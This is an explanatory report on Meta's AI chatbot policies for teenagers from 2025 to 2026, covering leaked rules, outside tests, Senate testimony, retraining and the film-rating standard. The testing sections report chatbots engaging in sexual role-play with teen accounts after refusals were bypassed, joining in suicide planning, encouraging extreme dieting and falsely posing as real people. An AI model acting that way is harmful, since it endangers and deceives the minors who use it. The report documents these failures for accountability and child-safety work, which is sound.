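# Meta's changes to its AI chatbot rules for teenagers, 2025 to 2026

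## What Meta's chatbots were allowed to say to minors before August 2025

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, lets people as young as 13 talk to the AI chatbots in its apps. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules had allowed them to hold romantic conversations with children. Over the next sixteen months Meta retrained the chatbots, limited and then paused teenagers' access to some of them, adopted a content standard modelled on film ratings and gave parents new controls. During this period, members of Congress, state attorneys general, whistleblowers and the courts pressed the company.

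Meta AI is the company's general-purpose assistant, which answers questions, suggests ideas and makes small talk. People can use it in Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, or in its own app. Nearly a billion people were using it each month by May 2025, according to a letter to Meta from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and colleagues from other states. AI characters are chatbots with a set persona, which people talk to one on one. Meta made some, such as "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach", and users built many more with a tool called AI Studio. On Instagram, the characters appear in the message list among the accounts of real friends, as testers noted in *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families.

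Meta places users aged 13 to 17 in Teen Accounts, which have protective settings switched on by default. Parents can also link their own account to their teenager's, which is known as supervision. In April 2025 Meta said parents would be able to see which chatbots their teenager had talked to in the past seven days, according to the BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*. Four months later Common Sense Media told parents that they could neither monitor nor block these conversations. Because children can enter a false birth date, Meta also uses age prediction software, which estimates from an account's data whether its user is under 18.

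### The Content Risk Standards

Meta's rulebook "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which ran to more than 200 pages, defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Reuters described it on 14 August 2025 in a report that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reprinted as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules set the outer limit of what a chatbot could produce, so an acceptable reply was not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

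Such a rulebook affects a chatbot indirectly, because people consult it when they write or grade sample replies, and the model learns from their judgements. In *15th August 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best available evidence of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies would be more open about them.

Meta's rules made it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but unacceptable to describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that took this wording from the Reuters report. Sample replies showed staff how to apply the rules. In one that Meta marked acceptable, the chatbot responded to a shirtless eight-year-old by lavishly praising the child's body. The rules also barred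 replies that described a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, criticized that age limit. In *Meta's AI Chatbot*, it inferred that Meta found such descriptions acceptable for 13- to 17-year-olds. The inference is natural, but Reuters quoted no line explicitly allowing them for that age group.

The document also covered subjects other than children. It allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a damaging story about a living member of the British royal family if a disclaimer marked the story as untrue. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that there was a clear moral and technical difference between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing the material itself, though the legal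 question was unsettled.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that Meta had removed them, and that it should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualises children, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Dawn's reprint contains no challenge from Meta to the quoted wording or to the list of departments that signed off. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about. It did not comment on the race and royal examples and declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not check what, if anything, had replaced the deleted passages.

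"Erroneous" is an odd word for rules that several departments had approved, though an honest mistake is possible because a bad example can go unnoticed in a 200-page document. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters sent its questions. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts took this delay as evidence that the company had no regard for child safety. Better evidence on whether the permission was a mistake comes from inside Meta.

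### How the rules arose

Four months before the Reuters report, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) traced the loosening of the rules to 2023. At Defcon, a large hacker conference, contestants tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's resisted better than its rivals' but was duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was playing it too safe. The team relaxed the limits, including by exempting romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content.

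Staff warned at the time that the exception would give minors access to chatbots that would engage in sexual fantasy, and adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors. They asked for changes on both points. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companionship chatbots to older teenagers. In late 2024, after more senior executives joined the lobbying, he approved barring registered teen accounts from user-made characters. Meta AI itself stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. Most of this account comes from unnamed employees, although the Journal also saw documents from the time about the late-2024 decision. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

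Dated internal emails and messages from Meta became public on 26 January 2026. New Mexico had obtained them in a lawsuit in which its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused the company of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. DZRH News, a Philippine broadcaster, carried the Reuters account of them as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The case later led to a $375 million jury verdict and a further $567 million order, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

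The messages date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its companion chatbots. In January Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to market romantic characters under 18 to adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Their concern was adults courting fictional minors. Other messages dealt with real ones:

- In February an employee, whose name is blacked out, relayed Zuckerberg's view that Meta should block "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers, and should stop adults from using underage characters for romance.
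- A summary of a meeting on 20 February recorded that Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame its approach around choice and "non-censorship".
- In March two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romance chatbots which under-18s would be allowed to use. One said that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off.

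Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also expressed doubts in an undated email. He worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta really wanted its products "to be known for" that.

New Mexico's attorney general went further than any single message, alleging that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and pointed to the February message, in which Zuckerberg is described as asking for limits. Reuters found nothing in the filing that came directly from Zuckerberg, so both sides were relying on other people's accounts.

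The February message helps Meta less than Stone suggested. As relayed, Zuckerberg's limit for teenagers covered explicit talk, perhaps only for the younger ones, and did not cover romantic talk. The Content Risk Standards set nearly the same limit. The similarity doesn't prove that one led to the other, but it makes the permission for romantic talk look more like a deliberate policy than an error in the examples.

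### What testers found

Meta's chatbots behaved worse than its written rules allowed. From January 2025, reporters at The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and with user-made characters, posing as users of different ages. Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester opened by giving an age and a school grade. It often resisted at first or steered the scene towards something harmless, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. A Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even for a user who claimed to be 13.

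Replies like these would have violated even the permissive Content Risk Standards, which prohibited describing sexual acts to a child. Meta's rules allowed too much, and its chatbots also didn't stay within them.

Meta called the Journal's method "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The criticism has some merit, because reporters who look for failures can show that they are possible, but not how many teenagers encounter them. Still, after seeing the findings, Meta gave accounts registered to teenagers a version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing. Shortly before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often played along with users who said they were underage, which suggests that the fix depended on the age registered to the account.

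On 28 August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) published the next large outside test, a risk assessment of Meta AI and the AI characters that covered much more than sex. Testers worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation and used accounts set up to look like teenagers' on Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. They tried both single questions and long exchanges, with prompts that imitated the way young people talk. Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments* describes this method. Sample chats came from accounts with a stated age of 14.

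Robbie Torney, who ran the organisation's AI programmes, told a Senate subcommittee that only about one in five conversations with clear self-harm or suicide content triggered an appropriate crisis response. This is the figure most often repeated, but *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) does not give the number of conversations behind it, so its precision is hard to judge. In one chat, a tester announced an immediate intention to die, and Meta AI urged the tester to talk to someone but supplied no crisis resources. In other chats, Meta AI joined in planning a joint suicide.

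Meta AI's memory feature worsened its handling of eating disorders. The feature stores details about users to personalise later chats. For one test account, it kept a series of falling body weights and the fact that the user no longer felt hunger, but dropped that she loved her sister and liked history class. Meta AI then brought up the weight goals in later conversations. It also helped plan a regimen of severe calorie restriction and heavy exercise, and recommended weight-loss influencers to accounts that showed signs of an eating disorder.

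The characters presented themselves as real people. One told a tester that it had seen her in the school hallway, and others described their families and school days. Common Sense Media argued that a teenager who believes such a friendship is real is more likely to take the chatbot's advice and share private information.

The organisation rated the risk to teenagers "unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI in any form. Its assessment also found, in Meta's favour, that the filters caught sexual content on teen accounts much better than before the spring fixes and that crisis resources appeared in some chats. The filters still let some explicit role-play through and missed a tester's account of being groomed by a teacher. The assessment lists user-made characters among those open to teenagers, which is hard to reconcile with the Journal's report that Zuckerberg had approved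 barring teen accounts from them months earlier.

Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* reported that Meta replied the next day that it had built protections for teenagers into its AI products from the start, including safe responses to prompts about self-harm and disordered eating. Meta announced at the same time that it was retraining the chatbots. Torney said that testers could still get harmful replies from Meta AI on 12 September. By November, Common Sense Media (2025) found that the leading chatbots, including Meta AI, had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but it still judged them unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support.

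Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University and an expert witness in New Mexico's case, cited results from Meta's internal tests in which its chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The 67% figure is the worst result, not an average. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found*, published on 16 February 2026, reported that the product in the internal tests it covered was unreleased. A failure rate from an unreleased product shows what Meta knew about the difficulty of the problem, but it is weak evidence about the chatbots teenagers were using.

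### The first official reactions

On 27 May 2025, a month after the Journal's article and well before the Reuters report, attorneys general's offices from 28 states wrote to Meta's chief legal officer. The South Carolina Attorney General and the other signatories asked six questions, including whether users under 18 could still get sexual or romantic role-play from Meta AI and whether Meta intended to stop it. They wanted answers by 10 June. Meta deleted the lines that permitted romantic role-play with minors about two months after the letter.

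In response to the Reuters report, Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, wrote to Zuckerberg on 15 August to announce an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he said he would examine whether Meta's AI products enabled the exploitation of children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He told Meta to preserve its records and, by 19 September, to produce every draft and version of the Content Risk Standards, its safety reviews and incident logs, and its methods for blocking romantic exchanges with minors, including what it did when it did not know a user's age. He also demanded documents showing who had decided to remove the passages, when and why, which could establish whether the permission was a mistake.

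Also on 15 August, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. Three days later, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Meta AI Studio and a rival company, Character.AI, over privacy and what he considered deceptive mental health services, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*.

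On 25 August, a bipartisan group of 44 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, singling out Meta's rules. Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, one of the letter's leaders, contrasted an algorithm that goes astray, which a company can fix, with people in charge who adopt guidelines "that affirmatively authorize grooming". The subtitle of his office's announcement, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), said Meta had approved "sexualized roleplay" with children as young as eight. This was stronger than the wording Reuters had quoted, which allowed romantic and sensual talk but barred descriptions of sexual acts. The attorneys general ended by warning the companies, "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They proposed no specific enforcement action, as the National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged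 when it released the letter.

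## The interim changes of August 2025 and the testimony to Congress

On 29 August 2025, four days after the attorneys general's letter, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers, and to point them to expert help instead. It would also limit teenagers to a select group of AI characters built around subjects such as education and creativity. Teenagers would lose access to personas like "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025).

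Stephanie Otway, a Meta spokesperson, called these "interim changes" and admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, yet she also described the new limits to Engadget as "an extra precaution". MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* reported that Meta acknowledged having allowed its chatbots to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance. Two weeks earlier, Andy Stone had conceded only that some passages in the Content Risk Standards were erroneous and contradicted Meta's policies.

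Stone told Reuters that both measures were temporary steps while Meta developed longer-term ones, as Singh reported in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*. The changes would reach teenagers over the following few weeks, and only in English-speaking countries. That excluded Brazil, whose authorities had acted against Meta's chatbots that month.

### How the two measures differ

Retraining gives a model a strong tendency to produce replies like the approved ones in conversations similar to the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee them. A long role-play, or a conversation in which a teenager only hints at self-harm, may differ enough from those examples for the old behaviour to return. The Wall Street Journal's testers had got past Meta AI's refusals in a similar way.

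The limit on characters works differently because the app checks the age on the account and doesn't offer restricted characters to teenagers, so no prompt can get a bad reply from them. The weak point is the age check, because a 14-year-old whose account lists their age as 20 still sees every character unless Meta's software identifies them as a teenager.

The limit also did not cover Meta AI, the general assistant, which remained open to every teenager. Many of Common Sense Media's most alarming conversations had been with Meta AI. Meta was relying on retraining for that product.

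Meta did not disclose how it was retraining the models, what its own tests showed before and after, or when the interim period would end. Outside testers could provide some of this information, but Torney (2025) told senators in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* that the platforms' terms of service create "significant legal uncertainty" for independent safety testing.

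The earliest outside evidence came from Torney, who testified on 16 September that Meta AI had still been giving his researchers dangerous material on self-harm and eating disorders the night before. That was 17 days after the announcement and within the few weeks Meta had given itself to make the changes, so the test accounts may not yet have had the retrained version. The result shows that the protection was not yet dependable, but it is weaker evidence of how well the protection worked once the rollout was complete.

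### Whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss self-harm

Some teenagers will tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts before they tell anyone else. If the chatbot is banned from discussing suicide, a flat refusal could leave them without help or teach them not to raise the matter again. Meta's August plan did include directing teenagers to expert help, but a chatbot that only changes the subject and gives a phone number may feel much the same to them as one that refuses.

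Meta had narrowed its wording by October. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) said that AI characters should not engage in "age-inappropriate discussions" of self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, or in conversations that encourage or enable them. Meta's AIs should "respond safely" and direct teenagers to experts or support "when appropriate". Adam Mosseri runs Instagram and Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer, so this was the company's considered position. It answers much of the objection, because a chatbot may now reply to a distressed teenager. It also gives Meta more discretion, because the August version was simple enough for an outsider to catch a violation, but nobody outside the company can say exactly where an age-appropriate discussion of suicide ends.

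Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son Adam killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Raine argued for the stricter rule, telling senators that a chatbot should not engage with a minor on self-harm or suicide "whatsoever". He said the companies could clearly do this, since ChatGPT already shut down some politically sensitive conversations. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), ChatGPT referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times but kept discussing suicide with him when he ignored the referrals.

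The case is strong evidence that a referral isn't enough if the conversation then continues as before, but it is weaker evidence for total refusal. Raine also said that Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently when he wrote that he wanted his family to find out and stop him. Adam needed a good answer at that moment. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who testified for the American Psychological Association, described roughly what the chatbot should do. At the first warning signs, it should tell the user to talk to a human and stop trying to prolong the exchange. Meta's October wording permits that reply but doesn't guarantee it.

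### What former Meta employees told the Senate

On 9 September 2025, less than two weeks after the announcement, two former Meta researchers testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. They spoke mostly about virtual reality (VR), in which a user wears a headset and meets other people as animated figures. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the transcript as *Hidden Harms* (2026).

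Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist by training, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, where he led safety research on Facebook Marketplace and then on VR. Cayce Savage worked there from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young people's safety in VR. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

Their main allegation was that Meta had taken control of its own safety research to avoid knowing about harm. They said that after Frances Haugen, an earlier whistleblower, exposed internal findings about teenagers' mental health in 2021, lawyers began reviewing sensitive studies at every stage. The lawyers ruled out topics, rewrote survey questions, removed findings from reports and decided who could read them. Sattizahn said that lawyers also insisted that outside contractors collect the data, so that Meta could have anything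 "too sensitive" erased.

The most specific example came from Germany, where Meta resumed headset sales in 2022. When the researchers visited a family's home there, a boy told them that strangers in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine, and asked him for nude photos. Sattizahn testified that Meta had the team delete its notes and recordings.

Savage described Project Horton, a study she had proposed on how to determine VR users' real ages. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, but the company then cancelled it without explanation. Savage believed Meta feared the results because accurate ages would force it to close a large number of accounts.

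Meta rejected the account as a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Its spokespeople, Dani Lever and Andy Stone, made several more specific replies to The Washington Post and on social media, and the two witnesses answered them in writing after the hearing:

- **The deletion in Germany.** Lever neither confirmed nor denied it, but said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, replied that the team had not interviewed the younger child or recorded anything that identified him, and that the mother had consented.
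- **The lawyers' role.** Meta said lawyers gave advice, never edited results and could not approve or reject a study. Both witnesses called this false from their own experience.
- **Project Horton.** Lever said research leaders dropped it because Meta was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, pointed out that the parental tools were already public when Meta approved the project, and that false birth dates were the reason for proposing it.
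- **The amount of research.** Stone said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Savage noted that an approved study isn't always a completed one, as Project Horton showed.

Meta's privacy argument is the hardest of its replies to judge. The witnesses are researchers, not lawyers, and European law protects people's personal information even if they weren't the ones interviewed. Meta's replies on the other points are weaker. It cited the number of studies, which doesn't address the complaint that lawyers removed material from them. Senator Richard Blumenthal also read out a Meta lawyer's advice, quoted by The Washington Post, to phrase questions so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". Meta said the lawyer was only keeping the researcher to the study's approved purpose. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict the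 witnesses' claim that lawyers shaped what the company learned.

Neither witness had inside knowledge of the chatbots. Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that both had left before Meta's current push into generative AI, and Sattizahn said he had never worked on the Meta AI chatbot team. When asked, both said that the romantic conversations did not surprise them and that Meta's promises to make the chatbots safer gave them no comfort. Sattizahn's reason was that he had worked on ranking, the software that decides which posts people see, and Meta had failed to make even this simpler technology safe. Their answers are informed opinions about the company's habits, but they do not show whether the August retraining worked.

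Some of the VR testimony is relevant to the chatbots because Meta protects teenagers in similar ways across its products. Both witnesses wrote that default settings for teenagers help only if Meta knows which users are teenagers, and that its age data were unreliable. Sattizahn recalled that between 2% and 10% of VR users had parental supervision in place, and that an internal Instagram report had judged such controls insufficient as early as 2018. He was speaking from memory, and the VR figures may not apply to phone apps. Still, his account suggests that the existence of a parental control is not enough to show that it protects teenagers.

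### The hearing on chatbot harms

A week later, on 16 September, Senator Hawley's subcommittee heard from three parents and two experts. Hawley had asked Zuckerberg to come or send someone, but no one from Meta appeared.

None of the parents' cases involved a Meta product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, which had engaged him in sexual role-play. A Texas mother, who testified as Jane Doe, said chatbots on the same service had encouraged her son to harm himself and turned him against his family. He was living in a residential treatment centre. Raine spoke about ChatGPT. Hawley tied these cases to Meta by displaying the line from the Content Risk Standards that allowed romantic conversations with children, and told the mothers that Meta was a different company but had "the same policy". The comparison is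 a fair warning about what such conversations can do, but it isn't evidence that Meta's chatbots caused similar deaths.

Doe's testimony also casts doubt on whether parents can solve the problem. She had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts. He got past the precautions anyway, and she found the conversations only when she searched his phone. Torney said Common Sense Media's polling found that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while only 37% of parents knew that their children used AI.

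Torney was the only witness with direct evidence about Meta. He said Meta AI and Character.AI were among the worst products his organisation, Common Sense Media, had tested. When it shared its findings with Meta, the company's crisis communications team responded, but its trust and safety team did not. Torney asked Congress to require reliable age checks, safety testing and public reporting of failures, and to keep AI companions away from minors. Garcia also wanted chatbots closed to under-18s. Meta's August limit fell well short of this because it still let teenagers use a smaller set of characters.

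Prinstein's criticism would apply to those remaining characters even if they never mentioned sex or suicide. He argued that chatbots agree with almost everything, while adolescents need small conflicts with real people to learn empathy and compromise. Time with a chatbot can replace that practice. He considered the content less dangerous than design that keeps young people engaged and makes them believe the chatbot is human. Meta's interim changes dealt with subjects of conversation and did not address that design. A character that helps with homework can still pose as a real person, as other characters had in Common Sense Media's tests. Prinstein acknowledged that research on AI's long-term effects had barely begun, so his argument rests mainly on what psychologists know about adolescent friendship.

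Senators demanded documents after both hearings. On 17 September a bipartisan group asked Zuckerberg for Meta's research on under-13s, its rules for reviewing research proposals and its data on how well parental tools worked, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025). The next day Hawley asked Meta and four other companies for all communications about their chatbot policies, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

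### The test of Instagram's safety tools

Later that month Arturo Béjar, another former Meta employee, published evidence on whether the company's advertised protections work, a question the researchers had raised. Béjar, who had testified to the Senate in 2023 about teenagers' harmful experiences on Instagram, tested the safety features of Teen Accounts. He worked with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research centre based at New York University and Northeastern University, and with three campaign groups, Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS. Their report was Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025).

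According to Fairplay, Béjar tried the tools on test accounts in March 2025, and the research centre worked with him in June and July to verify the results. The BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* reported that, of 47 tools, eight worked effectively and nine reduced harm but had limitations. The other 30, or 64%, were substantially ineffective or no longer existed.

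Stone called the report "a highly subjective, misleading assessment" that misrepresented Meta's efforts. The charge of subjectivity is partly fair, because deciding that a tool is substantially ineffective takes judgement, and Fairplay was campaigning for stricter laws at the time. But whether a tool still exists is a matter of fact, and the combined figure of 30 doesn't separate the missing tools from those that performed badly. The problem isn't limited to Instagram. *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a report featured by the Social Science Research Council, tested 86 child-safety features on four platforms, including Snapchat and TikTok, and found that 51 failed.

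The Instagram test ended before Meta retrained its chatbots, so it can't show whether the retraining worked. But it is a reason not to assume that an announced safeguard works, especially when the company publishes no results of its own.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had the power to demand such results. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI) to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do to limit harm to children. The companies had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

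Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pressed for the study. In a statement on the orders, Holyoak cited reports that companies might have released chatbots despite warnings from their own employees that they were not doing enough to protect young users. Messages released in New Mexico's case later showed that Meta's staff had given such warnings.

The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The companies had to answer, but the orders did not require Meta to change its chatbots or keep the interim limits in place. The agency appears to have published no findings from the study by December 2026.

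## The film-rating standard and the parental controls announced in October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that film ratings would guide what teenagers saw on Instagram and what its chatbots told them. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group of the big American film studios, runs the ratings, which range from G to NC-17. A PG-13 rating warns parents that some of a film may not suit children under 13. Under Meta's original wording, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Instagram Says It's Limiting Teens to PG-13 Content*, its chatbots should not give teenagers "age-inappropriate responses that would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie". After a trademark dispute, Meta replaced "a PG-13 movie" with "a movie rated for ages 13+", and the PG-13 rule became the 13+ standard.

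Meta's announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), was mostly about posts. Meta would hide or stop recommending posts with strong language, risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia, and block teenagers' searches for words such as "gore". The changes began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to finish them there by the end of the year. Teenagers could not leave the new default setting without a parent's permission. According to Meta's guide for families, parents can give that permission only through supervision.

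Parents who find the default too permissive can choose Limited Content, a stricter setting that filters out more posts and stops teenagers from seeing, writing or receiving comments. Meta said this setting would also further restrict teenagers' AI conversations from 2026, but did not say how. In April 2026 it extended both settings to more countries. Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) describes Limited Content's effect on posts and comments but does not mention the promised AI limits. Meta may still have introduced them, but parents could not learn from that page how the setting affected AI conversations.

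Meta supported the change with surveys. Ipsos (2025), a polling company that Meta had hired, found that nine in ten American parents of teenagers thought the film comparison would make it easier to understand what their children were likely to see, including 41% who thought it would make it much easier. Parents around the world also rated Instagram posts more than three million times, and Meta used their answers to refine its guidelines. Both the survey and the ratings concerned posts, and Meta gave no comparable figures for chatbot replies.

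### How well a film rating fits a chatbot

The Motion Picture Association's rating board consists of parents, who watch each film in full and vote on a rating that most American parents would agree with. Filmmakers can appeal the rating. The board's job is to inform parents about individual films, not to decide what filmmakers may include, according to the association's *Classification and Rating Rules*.

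A panel of parents can rate a finished film, but a chatbot writes each reply for one user, who reads it before any rater could. Meta therefore has to apply the standard in advance through training, or during the conversation with automatic filters. Both methods require predicting how the panel would judge sentences that nobody has seen before.

Film ratings also depend on quantity, which is hard to apply to short videos or chatbots. A PG-13 film can generally include one use of the word "fuck". Jacobs and Holtermann (2026), in *How Instagram's 'PG-13' branding for teens unraveled*, reported that Instagram's staff wondered whether every video of a few seconds should be allowed one too. The staff decided to leave posts with strong swearing on the app but not recommend them to teenagers. That compromise doesn't work for a chatbot, which either writes the word or doesn't. It is also unclear whether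 a chatbot would be allowed one use per reply, per conversation or per year of conversations.

The biggest difference between a film and a chatbot is that a chatbot talks with the person using it. Instagram's staff recognised a similar problem with stunts. A PG-13 film can show Tom Cruise riding a motorcycle off a cliff, but they chose not to recommend amateur stunts that a teenager might copy. The same reasoning should make Meta's chatbot rules stricter than the film standard. A mature theme alone never earns a film a rating above PG-13, according to the Motion Picture Association's *PG-13* (2022). A film about an eating disorder could therefore be rated PG-13, but a chatbot that discusses the subject with a teenager who has one may influence what that teenager eats the next day. Meta kept a separate rule on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, so it was not relying on the film standard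 alone for those subjects.

The film standard could be looser about romance than the August rule. The MPA's definition allows more "sensuality" in PG-13 films than in PG films, and many PG-13 films are love stories. If a 14-year-old asked Meta AI to play a classmate at a school dance, the chatbot might answer, in character, that it had been hoping all evening for this dance. That line would be unremarkable in a PG-13 film, and the Content Risk Standards would have allowed it. But under the August changes, Meta was training its chatbots to avoid "potentially inappropriate" romance with teenagers, so the safer reply would be to decline the role. The film standard alone could therefore bring back some of the mild romantic talk that had caused the scandal.

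Three days later Mosseri and Wang confirmed that, in addition to the film-rating standard, teenagers could still use only a limited group of AI characters, which excluded romantic ones. That restriction doesn't cover Meta AI, the chatbot in the example. Meta did not say which rule applies when a reply would suit a PG-13 film but is still romantic.

Meta's rules for posts were already stricter than the rating in places. Engadget's *The MPA tells Meta to stop using PG-13 to describe teen accounts* noted that teenagers were no longer supposed to see sexually suggestive posts, though PG-13 films often contain such material, and found the comparison vague and confusing for this reason. A parent who knows the rating well could still be wrong about what Instagram allows, and would have even less information about what the chatbots allow.

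### The dispute with the Motion Picture Association

The MPA objected on the day of the announcement. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said that Meta had not contacted the association and that any claim of a connection to its ratings was inaccurate.

On 28 October the MPA sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the rating system (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*). The demand therefore covered the chatbots too. The MPA's lawyer, Naresh Kilaru, called the claim that PG-13 standards would guide Meta's policies "literally false and highly misleading", according to *Motion Picture Trade Group Pans Instagram's Use of "PG-13"* (Finnegan, 2025), published by Kilaru's law firm.

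Kilaru's main argument was that parents on the ratings board watch a whole film and weigh each element in context, while Meta appeared to rely heavily on AI. Meta's restrictions therefore "literally cannot be" guided by the rating, according to the letter quoted in TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'*. The MPA also worried that parents let down by Instagram's filters might begin to doubt film ratings. In support, Kilaru cited a 2025 report in which researchers testing Teen Accounts found sexual content and material on self-harm and eating disorders.

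Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, answered that the company had "never claimed Instagram content would be assessed by the MPA's ratings board". Meta said it had used the term in good faith to tell parents what to expect. It called this nominative fair use, a trademark doctrine that lets a company use another's trademark to refer to the owner's product. Meta officials also pointed out that people reviewed content alongside the software and tens of thousands of parents had judged sample posts.

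No court decided the question, and each side had a point. A company can use the criteria for a rating without using the panel that applies them. But a parent who hears "PG-13" may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the material, and nobody checks a chatbot's reply before a teenager reads it.

Meta gave way to the Motion Picture Association in stages. On 19 December it edited its announcement to say that the settings were "inspired" by film ratings for ages 13 and up, rather than "guided" by PG-13. Two unnamed people told Jacobs and Holtermann that Meta and the association met with a mediator in February 2026. The two sides announced an agreement on 31 March. Meta would "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 when describing Teen Accounts and add a disclaimer, and the terms took effect on 15 April, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References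 for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026).

Meta says in the disclaimer that it did not work with the MPA, and that the MPA does not rate anything on Instagram or endorse the settings. It says it "drew inspiration" from the MPA's public guidelines, and warns that its moderation systems differ from a ratings board, "so the experience may not be exactly the same". On 16 April Meta added similar text to Mosseri and Wang's post about AI.

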